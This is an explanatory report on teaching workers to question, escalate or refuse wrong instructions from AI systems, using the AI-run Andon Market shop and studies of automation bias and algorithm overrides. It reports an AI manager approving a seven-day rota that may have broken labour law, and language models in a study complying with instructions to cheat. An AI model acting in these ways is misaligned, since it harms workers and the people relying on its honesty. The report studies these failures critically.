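# Teaching People to Refuse or Escalate a Mistaken Instruction from an AI System

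## Instructions from AI systems and the ways to answer them

An instruction from an AI system is a directive to a person whose employer, client or commander expects them to carry it out. It may specify which item to pack, which patient to see next, which target to examine or which shift to work. Some of these instructions are based on wrong facts, some would hurt someone and some break the law, so people need to know when to follow them and when to object. Teaching this draws on the older practices of airlines, which train co-pilots to challenge captains, and armies, which teach soldiers that they must not obey some orders.

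### Instruction and advice

The same words on a screen can be advice or an instruction, depending on what happens to a person who does not follow them. Advice leaves the decision with the person who receives it. A radiologist who sees a program's suggested finding beside a mammogram may weigh it and reject it, and doing so is part of the job. A warehouse worker whose scanner names the next shelf has no such decision to make, and will be asked why if he goes to a different one.

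Pace, ratings and discipline can turn a suggestion from an AI system into an order, even if no one says so. Tangermann's *Amazon Used An AI to Automatically Fire Low-Productivity Workers* describes documents showing that Amazon used a computer system to track and dismiss hundreds of warehouse employees who missed their productivity targets, though the computer did not make every decision. Under such a target, a worker who stops to question a prompt loses output. AlgorithmWatch's *AI & labor law* singles out platform work, such as delivery through an app, as a field where automated systems control workers. A courier may be formally free to decline a job, but the offer is in effect an order if each decline lowers the rating used to decide the next offer.

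Hospitals and armies call an AI system's output a "recommendation", but the person who receives it may have little time to weigh it as advice. A ranked list of patients is close to an order for a doctor who has forty people waiting and no time to reread the notes. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses Lavender, a system that produced lists of potential targets for the Israel Defense Forces during the Gaza war. Evidence suggests that analysts often approved its targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes within a few seconds. According to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which the paper cites, people over-rely on an automated aid more when it recommends a specific action than when it only supports their own analysis.

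*Worker Power and the Voice in the AI Response Report* (Center for Labor and Just Economy, 2024) notes that when technology replaces direct supervisors, it can also remove the people whom workers could petition about rules and practices. It is therefore safest for trainers to treat as an instruction anything a person cannot decline without negative consequences, however the software labels it.

### Andon Market

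One of the fullest public records of people working under instructions from an AI system comes from Andon Market, a small shop on Union Street in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a startup that tests whether AI agents can run real businesses, took a three-year lease there at $7,500 a month. It put $100,000 in a bank account, gave a debit card to an agent called Luna and told it to make a profit. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the painters, advertised the jobs and interviewed the applicants. It gives the shop's opening date as 10 April 2026, while Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) gives it as 1 April. Luna has managed the shop's handful of staff since then.

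Luna cannot stock a shelf, unlock a door or stop a shoplifter, so it tells people to do these things, mostly over Slack. Many of its requests were trivial. In April a reporter, writing in Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, saw Luna ask the staff to photograph the shop "whenever there's a natural moment". Others affected people's hours and pay, because Luna drew up the schedule and sometimes cancelled shifts unexpectedly. A few were outright prohibitions. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes an employee who asked to go out for snacks on the company card. Luna agreed, then reversed its decision, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. When the employee announced another trip to a store, Luna told them to "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

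That last instruction was sound, but many others were not. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus on sale. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* recounts that Luna lost the staff rota the day after opening and emailed every employee to ask that someone come in. Later in April, its scheduling errors kept the shop shut for three days. It also decided on a whim not to staff a busy weekend as planned, then reversed the decision after discussing it with the team. More seriously, Luna approved a seven-day working week that may have breached California labour law, according to TechFeed. The law can require premium pay for a seventh consecutive day.

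The staff also had trouble when Luna was offline, as John Torous and Jill Noorily, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, found in June when they tried to buy mugs. The employee on duty could not accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised the staff to do so. The purchase then took about two weeks of email, with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

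Luna's best-known decision was to recommend dismissing an employee. It had written an attendance policy in the spring and then lost track of it, while the employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Accounts of the intervening months are hard to reconcile. The Next Web writes that Luna issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training. TechFeed, summarising an earlier report by Andon Labs on this shop and a sister café in Stockholm, says that the two AI managers let 27 unannounced late arrivals pass without issuing a warning and approved all 26 requests for leave. Either way, nothing happened to the employee's contract until the lab told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. "We had to remind her to act", the company wrote in August, in a post that The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes. Luna then recommended dismissal and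 advised that the news should come in a conversation. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Humans reviewed much less of Luna's day-to-day work. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, lists stock orders, art consignment deals and changes to employees' schedules among the decisions that no human approved beforehand. Luna did take a broken checkout tool straight to "the Board", its name for the humans above it. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but this one agrees with what reporters saw. The lab stepped in on personnel problems, such as how to pay people for cancelled shifts, and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said it would also step in over an illegal or unethical decision. So the staff were the first people able to check the instructions they received most often.

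Other workplaces will differ from this one. Andon Labs profits from attention to the shop, and it employs the staff itself on guaranteed pay (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). An employee therefore risks less by arguing with Luna than by arguing with a manager who controls their pay. One worker told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity", while Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes others who called the experience "nauseating and disgusting". The software has also changed. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published in December, shows a screen in the shop displaying the name Claude Fable 5.2, a much newer model. The mistakes from the spring are therefore a poor guide to how often Luna errs now, but they are still good examples of how an AI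 manager can err.

### The four answers

A person who receives an instruction can do one of four things openly:

- comply, which means carrying out the instruction as given;
- ask, which means putting a question or a missing fact to the system before acting, and leaving the decision with it;
- escalate, which means passing the instruction to someone with the authority to confirm, change or cancel it;
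- refuse, which means declining to carry it out and giving the reason.

Each response can take time, cause harm or lose goodwill. People also combine them. For example, someone who refuses to switch on a machine will normally escalate within the next minute. Asking differs from escalating in who replies. A question to Luna goes back to the process that produced the instruction, so if the mistake came from a lost file or a false assumption, the reply may repeat it.

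The snack run fits none of the four. The employee overrode Luna's decision with their own and, as Barmann tells the story, simply went. Refusal, as used here, is open and gives a reason, so that somebody can judge the refusal and, if the instruction was wrong, correct the instruction for the next person. When an employee disobeys quietly, the instruction stays in place and the employer learns nothing.

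### Five kinds of mistake

The right response to a mistaken instruction depends on what is wrong with it. Some instructions rest on a factual error. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how Mona, the AI agent that runs Andon Labs' café, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The staff pointed out the problem. Questioning the instruction is usually the right first step in such cases, because the person on the spot may be the only one who knows the relevant fact, and the instruction no longer makes sense once the system has it. If the system repeats the instruction unchanged, the matter should go to a human.

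Mona next suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. An unsafe instruction like this one reverses the order of steps. The person declines first, then asks or escalates with the oven off, because someone could be hurt before a reply arrives.

An unlawful instruction remains unlawful even if the AI system confirms it. If an employee had questioned the seven-day week and Luna had repeated the instruction, the law would not have changed. The person instructed can refuse or escalate to a human who is responsible for the employer's conduct. The choice depends on how clear the illegality is and on legal duties to obey or refuse, which differ greatly between a soldier and a shop assistant. Luna's roster was a hard case because the fault may have been in the pay rather than the work, in which case an employee could reasonably have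 worked the seventh day and escalated the issue of wages.

Some instructions are sensible, safe and lawful but still outside the system's authority. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) observe in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that what is appropriate between two parties depends on their roles. For example, a boss may give an employee orders that the employee may not give the boss. An AI manager has only the authority that its organisation gives it. Suppose Luna had told a shop assistant to dismiss the late colleague on the spot. The assistant might have agreed about the lateness but would still have needed to escalate, because only Andon Labs could say whether Luna had the power to order the dismissal. Asking Luna would not have settled the question, because Luna's own authority was in doubt.

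Some instructions are lawful, harmless and within the manager's remit, but worse than what a competent person would have chosen. Luna kept ordering candles in more scents than the shop could use, and Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. It is worth objecting once to such an instruction, as the staff found when they talked Luna out of leaving the weekend uncovered. If the instruction stands, the person should comply, because all managers make ordinary bad decisions and cannot manage a workforce that refuses every one of them.

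### How wrong instructions get through, and how training can fail

A person who knows how to answer a mistaken instruction must still notice the mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking the evidence oneself. During the Iraq War in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had acted on the system's threat classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were incorrect. Jovchevski and colleagues call this the strong form of the bias, in which people defer to the machine despite having contrary evidence in front of them. In the weak form, people do not look at the evidence at all.

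Complacency is close to the weak form. It means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A nurse might check every computer-generated dose against the chart in her first week but only one in fifty by her third month, even though the software makes errors just as often. She has then become complacent, even on a day when every dose is right.

People who rely on automated systems make two kinds of mistakes. A commission error is acting on a wrong output. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist instructed pilots with an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of these pilots, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a pilot on autopilot may let the aircraft drift from its planned altitude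 because no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter shows the drift.

These labels apply only where the person could have known better. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts who used Lavender had no reasonable time to verify a target, the resulting deaths are examples of wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation bias. The distinction matters to anyone commissioning a course because training can change how people use the evidence and time they have, but cannot provide evidence or time they lack.

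Training can also fail in two opposite ways. People may finish the course and keep obeying wrong instructions, like the pilots with the checklist, or they may start objecting to right ones. Researchers have found that some people who see an algorithm err keep rejecting its output even where it outperforms human judgement. A trainer therefore needs to measure both the catch rate (the share of wrong instructions that people object to) and the false objection rate (the share of right instructions that they object to). Suppose a system issues 1,000 instructions, of which 20 are wrong. A team that objects to 18 of the 20 has a catch rate of 90%, but if it also objects to one in ten of the 980 right instructions, its supervisor receives 116 objections, 98 of them groundless, and has good reason to stop reading them carefully.

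## How readily people obey an AI system

Before training begins, a trainer needs a rough idea of the workforce's existing catch rate and false objection rate. Asking people how they would behave is a poor way to estimate either. In August 2026, after news of the dismissal at Andon Market, the newsletter Daily Tech Insider asked its readers whether they would work for an AI boss. According to eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss* (2026), 85.4% said no and another 13.4% said maybe, but only with human oversight and a right of appeal. These readers chose to answer the poll, and the question was hypothetical. In experiments where a machine issues the rule or the order, people obey far more often than such answers suggest.

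### A pointless rule from ChatGPT

In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether people would follow a rule they had no ordinary reason to follow. They gave the same short task to 977 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

Twenty coins appear on a screen, and one disappears every second. Participants can press a "Stop" button at any time and keep the remaining coins, worth 10 cents each. The screen also shows a minus sign, which turns into a plus sign after 12 seconds. Participants know that the sign will change but not when. They also read a rule to press the button after the sign has changed. Anyone who obeys ends up with at most eight coins, or $0.80, while anyone who ignores the rule and stops at once can keep $2.00. Breaking the rule carries no penalty, and nobody else gains or loses from the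 choice. Participants must show that they understand the payments before they start.

The two groups differed only in what they read about the rule's author. One group (487 people) read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other (490 people) read that a fellow Prolific user had. In the ChatGPT group, 64.3% obeyed the rule, compared with 63.9% in the other group. The researchers had predicted more obedience to the human. They also checked that the experiment was large enough to detect a meaningful difference, and they could rule out a gap of 6.7 percentage points or more in either direction.

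Suri and colleagues explained why people obeyed using a framework that traces compliance to four causes: respect for rules as such, incentives, social expectations and concern for other people. In the coins task, the incentive favours breaking the rule and no other person is affected, so only respect for rules and social expectations can produce obedience. To measure the effect of social expectations, the researchers asked participants whether they would comply if different shares of other people disapproved of breaking the rule. In the ChatGPT group, 44% said they would comply if at most a fifth of others disapproved, rising to 74% if more than four-fifths did. About 35% said they would comply whatever others thought, and 18% said they would never comply. The group with the human rule setter gave similar answers.

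These answers matter to trainers because they are about colleagues as much as machines. A new employee who sees everyone else follow the scanner without question learns what the others expect, and so feels more pressure to follow its instructions, even ones that make no sense.

The experiment also measured how close people felt to the rule setter. Participants slid two circles, one for themselves and one for the other party, together or apart on an 11-point scale. They placed ChatGPT at 3.9 on average and a fellow Prolific user at 5.7, yet they obeyed both equally often. Within the ChatGPT group, 66.8% of those who felt closer to it followed the rule in the task itself, compared with 61.7% of the more distant half, a difference that could be due to chance. In answers about what people would do under different expectations, each extra point of closeness went with about two percentage points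 more compliance, for both the AI and the human. This correlation does not establish that a friendlier system would get people to obey more, but it gives some reason for care with an agent like Luna, which chats with its staff all day. General attitudes towards AI did not predict who obeyed ChatGPT.

The result has limits. Both groups saw the rule on a screen the researchers had designed, so some participants may have been obeying the researchers, regardless of who had picked the rule. ChatGPT also didn't employ the participants, whereas at work, pay and discipline usually favour obedience. This suggests that obedience to a harmless instruction from a system that sets people's shifts would be higher than the roughly two-thirds found here. And although the rule was pointless, following it harmed only the person who followed it.

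### Unethical instructions

People seem to distinguish more sharply between humans and machines when the instruction is unethical. In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) ran four experiments with 1,701 participants in total. Participants consistently followed unethical instructions less when they came from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The last experiment reproduced the finding with financial incentives, so it does not depend only on what people imagine they would do.

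Lanz and colleagues explain the gap by "perceived mind", or how far people believe that something can think, intend and feel. An employee who gets an unethical order from a human manager assumes that the manager has reasons for it and will be annoyed by a refusal. The same order from a program may carry less weight because no one seems to be behind it. In the first experiment, differences in perceived mind helped to account for the difference in obedience. That pattern could also arise if people who had decided to disobey then described the supervisor as mindless. The later experiments therefore varied perceived mind directly, between two AI supervisors in the second and between two human supervisors in the third. Comparing supervisors of the same kind separates the effect of perceived mind from the effect of the label "AI".

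The size of the gap also depended on participants' age and their general tendency to comply without dissent. If perceived mind explains the gap, the gap may shrink over time, because the experiments predate AI managers that could interview applicants and argue about the rota over Slack.

The two sets of results can both be right, and the difference between an arbitrary rule and an unethical one probably explains part of the contrast. In the terms that Suri and colleagues use, an unethical instruction brings in concern for other people, which the coins task leaves out. That concern gives everyone a reason to hesitate, but it doesn't explain why they hesitate more when the order comes from a machine. They may do so because a machine is harder to blame. A clerk who falsifies a form on a manager's orders can tell herself that the manager will answer for it, but she can't as easily say that of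 a program. With the coins there is nothing to be blamed for, so it makes no difference who set the rule.

The results might instead differ because the studies compared the AI with different humans. Lanz and colleagues used a supervisor, while Suri and colleagues used a stranger with no authority. If people rank an AI system below a boss but equal to a stranger, that could explain both results even if the content of the instruction made no difference. Earlier work with the coins task is some evidence against this. About 58% of participants obeyed when the experimenter had set the rule and 55% when another Prolific user had, so rank did not matter much there, although an experimenter is not a boss either. A study could settle the question by having human and AI supervisors each give both kinds of instruction to the same sort of employee.

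In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how often people refuse when another person tells them to cheat. In the task, a person rolls a die in private and reports the number, and higher reports earn more money. Reporting a six every time counts as full cheating. The researchers had 390 people write instructions for the task and gave these to 975 others, who earned money by following them. Almost everyone told to be honest obeyed. Of those told to cheat fully, about half refused, although refusing cost them money. Language models given the same instructions overwhelmingly complied.

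Half of the participants refused without any training, which is a high rate by the standards of obedience research, but the other half did not refuse. In two companion experiments, Köbis and colleagues let participants report their own die rolls without instructions, and about 95% were honest even though a lie would have paid more. The payments worked differently in the two settings, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that many people who would not cheat on their own will do it when told to.

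Resistance to a machine may weaken further when the dishonest act benefits the person who commits it. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2024) also used a die-roll task, but participants first read advice, some written by people and some by a language model. Advice to lie increased lying, while advice to be honest made little difference. The model's advice to lie had as much effect as the human advice, even when participants knew its source. Participants were advised to lie, not instructed to, and they may have used the advice as an excuse to take the money. Trainers should therefore not count on much natural resistance from, say, a salesman who is told by the system to read a misleading script and earns commission on the sales.

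### Robots in the experimenter's place

In the best-known experiments on obedience, run by the psychologist Stanley Milgram in the 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In the most famous version, about two-thirds continued to the maximum shock. Several teams have since used a robot as the experimenter, with mixed results.

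*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) used a tedious task instead of shocks. Participants renamed computer files by hand, and whenever they tried to stop, either a man or a small humanoid robot told them to continue. 86% of those instructed by the man continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% of those instructed by the robot. Fewer than thirty people took part, so the exact figures mean little, but it is informative that some participants argued with the robot and then went back to renaming files.

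Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot*, kept the shocks and found no such gap. About 90% of participants pressed every switch, whether a robot or a human gave the orders. The difference between the studies more likely comes from the robots, the settings or the small samples than from the task, since it would be odd if people were readier to defy a robot over dull clerical work than over hurting someone. In both studies the volunteers had come to a university and presumably assumed that the researchers endorsed the robot's orders. Employees can likewise assume that their company endorses an AI manager's orders, since somebody there must have put it in that role.

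### Wrong instructions that people do not check

In the experiments above, people could see what they were being asked to do. At work, many wrong instructions look exactly like right ones, so people obey without facing a choice. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies with students, measured how often this happens.

In the first study, students sat at a simulated cockpit display. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched gauges, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. These students knew the aid could be wrong but the display's gauges and map were always right. Over about an hour, the aid gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted. Students could see each mistake by glancing at another part of the same screen.

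On average, the students followed 3.92 of the six mistaken directives, catching about 35% of them. They did not believe the aid was always right. They guessed that its directives were correct about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments tended to make more errors. In a later study with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, the average was 3.25 of six, and the pairs did no better than the individuals.

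Skitka then studied why people follow a directive that the evidence contradicts. They might see the evidence and trust the computer more, or they might never look. She gave 70 other students a written emergency in which a flight computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges indicate that the other is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On average they had no preference for the computer, and they generally went with whichever source was more reliable. A second scenario, about a car with an engine warning, also gave an average very close to neutral.

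So the students did not seem to find a computer more believable than a gauge. In the written version, where the evidence was in front of them and they knew how reliable it was, they used it sensibly. In the simulator, where they also had to follow a target and press buttons, they probably did not look at it. The written version had no workload or time pressure, and some real operators do defer to a machine despite contrary evidence, as the Patriot crews did. Even so, an untrained person who follows a wrong instruction has more likely failed to check it than decided to trust it.

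Following an aid without checking it is sometimes reasonable. Across 100 events in the first study, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, and students without it to about 84. Students with the aid did much worse only on the few occasions when it was wrong or silent. When it failed to announce six events, they missed 2.44 of them on average, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Someone who obeys a good system without checking will do well on most days, and those good results also build the habit of not checking.

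Experienced professionals also follow mistaken automated instructions. In *Electronic Checklists*, the simulator study of the engine fire, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) compared two electronic checklists with a paper one. They concluded that the more automatic a procedure becomes, the less information crews gather for themselves. When a checklist reports the state of the aircraft, crews are more likely to rely on it instead of checking the aircraft. Crews also gathered less information when asked to perform the steps from memory. The high error rate with the automated checklist comes from a single simulated emergency, so it is better evidence that checklist design matters than of how often pilots in general obey a wrong checklist. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later tested pilots of aircraft with modern electronic displays in similar scenarios to study how automated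 cues replace a vigilant search for information.

### The editors who argued with ClueBot

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes resist strongly. Leeds School of Business' *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) summarises a January 2026 *MIS Quarterly* study by Jason Thatcher and four colleagues, which examined how Wikipedia volunteers reacted to a bot with authority over their work. The bot, ClueBot, began removing vandalism automatically in 2010. It caught about 70% of the edits that people had identified as vandalism, but it also overruled some legitimate contributors.

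The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders during the bot's approval process. Contributors who objected to the bot's judgements could not change it themselves, but they could go to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee could tell the developers to adjust it. The developers refined its rules and limited its authority, contributors gained formal ways to challenge its decisions, and its error rate fell over time.

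This case does not show that employees will stand up to an AI manager. Wikipedia's editors were unpaid, so ClueBot could undo their work but not cut their hours. They argued publicly and together, over weeks, with the bot's errors on public record. ClueBot also judged work that people had already done, rather than telling them what to do next. A warehouse worker with a scanner has a few seconds, is usually alone and may have no committee to write to. The case is better evidence of what people do once they can see a machine's mistakes and know who can correct them. It is weak evidence of how many people would object without those advantages.

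### What to assume about untrained people

A trainer can reasonably start by assuming that people will obey a harmless instruction from an AI system about as readily as one from a person, and that their opinions about AI will not change this much. Complaints about the new software don't show that anyone will disobey it, and people who say nothing may still disagree with it. In the coins task, the people who felt most distant from ChatGPT mostly followed its rule anyway.

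It is safest to assume that most factual errors will get through. The system in the earlier example issues 1,000 instructions, 20 of them wrong. If people caught errors at the same rate as Skitka's students, they would object to seven of the 20 and carry out 13. Real employees may do better because they know the work and can suffer from its mistakes, or worse because they have followed the same system for months without trouble. Some will have learned to override it, rightly or wrongly. The students' rate is only a starting estimate until a trainer has measured the employees' own rate.

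People are more likely to resist plainly unethical instructions, and they may resist an AI supervisor more than a human one. But if about half of people refuse a blatant instruction to cheat, an employer with two people on a shift cannot rely on either of them to refuse. Resistance also depends on recognising that something is wrong. A mistaken instruction to work a seventh day is harder to spot than a request to lie about a die roll, because it looks like any other line on the rota.

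The simulator results suggest that people follow many wrong instructions without first feeling a conflict that would call for courage. A course therefore needs to give people practice in checking the gauge as well as in speaking up about it, rather than spending most of its time on the courage to refuse.

Some people will need more training than others. In Skitka's first study, one of the 39 students followed none of the six wrong directives and nine followed all of them. A course designed for the average student would have bored the one who followed none, and it probably wouldn't have been enough for the nine who followed all six, so it is better to test people individually before teaching them.

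## When people override an algorithm, and whether they are right to

Skitka's students were simulating work they had never done, so their results don't show how well people check a system in a job they know. Other researchers have studied teachers, social workers, judges, packers and merchants who could override an algorithm's output. These studies show what leads people to do so and, in several cases, whether it improved the outcome.

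### A wrong mark from an AI grader

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 working teachers in Greece to review a mark that someone else had supposedly given. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before they collected the data. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, already marked 5 out of 10. A list beside it showed which of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was easy to calculate. In the harsh version, four answers were right and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one was right and the fair mark was 2. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest read that an AI system had.

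Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one, not how many teachers corrected the harsh mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points out. When the harsh mark came from a colleague, teachers were about 1.4 points out on average, so a little under half of the error remained. When the same mark came from an AI system, they were about 1.6 points out. After adjusting for the teachers' county, subject and background, the difference was 0.3 points, meaning that teachers' marks were 22% further from the fair one when the harsh mark came from the AI.

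When the mark was lenient, the averages were about 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Teachers therefore showed no extra deference to the AI when it was generous. They did leave more of the error in place than they had with harsh marks, whether the mark came from a colleague or the AI, perhaps because few teachers like to give a pupil a mark as low as 2.

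In an interview for Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou said that people read strictness in an AI as competence, which could explain why a harsh mark is more likely to stand when it comes from an AI. The teachers' ratings of the grader's ability statistically account for much of the difference. But the teachers gave those ratings after entering their marks, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague, so the explanation is tentative.

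The teachers' dislike of AI did not protect pupils from harsh AI marks. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was about −1. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant", Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. The extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers under 51, teachers with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and teachers confident with technology. Some of these groups' estimates overlap with those for the opposite groups, so a trainer should not pick trainees by age. Excusing teachers who are confident with technology would be just as unwise.

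Every mark in the experiment was wrong, so it could not measure how often people object to correct marks. It was also a short online survey, and the marks did not affect real pupils. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a registered plan for a follow-up trial to test whether explanations and contextual cues help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

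### What makes people depart from an algorithm

Researchers call a general reluctance to rely on algorithms "algorithm aversion". *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) defines it as preferring human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better. The paper also describes softer forms, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about which is better. Others use the term more narrowly, for people who stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

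*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) also reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. The kind of task may explain some of the conflict with findings of aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that most research on aversion concerns predictions, such as how well a student will do, where every forecaster is sometimes wrong. Most research on automation bias concerns cockpits and diagnosis, where there is a correct answer to find. A nurse could therefore be too quick both to accept a computed dose and to dismiss a forecast of which patients will miss their appointments.

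People who override an algorithm at work usually have a more specific reason than disliking algorithms. *Algorithm Aversion* studied ridesharing drivers who used a system that recommended where to look for passengers. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it conflicted with their own experience of that place at that time, or with what other drivers were doing. Either reason can be good or bad. For example, a driver may avoid the station on Tuesday mornings because she knows the early train no longer runs, or only because she once wasted an hour there.

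Some instructions are awkward to carry out. The Chinese retailer Alibaba uses an algorithm to tell warehouse workers which items to pack in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to Imdahl's academic presentation of the study, about three-quarters of box changes were to a larger box, and packing took about 50% longer.

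Sun and colleagues distinguish two causes of workers' deviations from the algorithm's instructions. In an "information deviation", the worker knows something the algorithm does not and has a better solution. In a "complexity deviation", the worker cannot or would rather not follow the instruction exactly. The algorithm's objective was to fill each box as fully as possible, and a tight arrangement that works on a computer can be hard to reproduce by hand with real parcels.

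The researchers changed the instructions instead of retraining the packers. They used machine learning to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. For the targeted packages, the new algorithm cut the rate of switching to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and reduced average packing time by 4.5%. When many employees override the same instruction, an employer should therefore check whether the instruction is practical before retraining them.

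How often people override a system also depends on the consequences they face for doing so. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail decisions that judges made with and without an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice may be the only one blamed if that person commits a crime.

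Public scrutiny can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. They went back to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants barely changed. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) describes a related pattern among caseworkers who assign homeless households to housing programmes. When places in a programme had just come free, the caseworkers directed more of their overrides towards it. The paper attributes this to overrides having a smaller downside and attracting less attention at those times.

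A low override rate can mean that the system is good or that people are afraid to contradict it. A trainer can't tell which by counting overrides, or whether the overrides were right.

### Overrides that corrected the system

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let De-Arteaga and colleagues see whether professionals notice a wrong output in real work. Screeners on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool, much simpler than a current AI system, that rated the risk in each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation. A screener could then close the case only with a supervisor's approval, so the mark was almost an instruction.

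Some of the database queries behind the score wrongly returned zeros, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high, although most errors were small. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

The screeners were good at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the true score was higher and around 30% if it was not. The investigators' findings supported these decisions. Of the families investigated in that range, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, but for only 15% of the others.

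Scores that were too high were harder to spot. Screeners investigated 66% of all the cases the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake, a small difference in the right direction. Below the highest range of scores, the researchers saw no clear pattern for overestimates. Caution may explain part of this, because wrongly closing a case may leave a child in danger, while an unnecessary investigation mostly wastes time and distresses a family.

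These screeners had several advantages. They could listen to the caller and look up the county's records, which still held the correct values. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would do as well. The tool gave no reasons for its scores, and it is unclear whether reasons would have helped. They might have exposed the false zeros, or they might have convinced the screeners that they didn't need to check the records.

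The same county's screeners also improved on the algorithm by reducing the racial gap in investigations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an analysis by Cheng and colleagues, which found that the gap between how often Black and white children's cases were investigated would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, and that the screeners' judgement narrowed it to 9%.

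More recent evidence comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial of a similar tool in another county that covered 4,681 referrals to child protection services. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could also consult a risk score. They did not have to look at it or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions.

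Children whose cases came with the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the comparison group. The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or sending more investigators to the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills analysed the notes of the teams' discussions to find out how. The score summarised a family's history, which seems to have freed the teams to discuss what the history left out, such as who now lived in the home and what had recently changed. Most of the gains came in the more complex cases.

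Grimon and Mills had to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, because letting it decide in the trial would have been neither legal nor practical. They concluded that the teams given its score probably did better. They also estimated the effect of requiring teams to investigate every family above a certain score, and found no sign that this would have improved on the teams' own choices.

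### Overrides that made decisions worse

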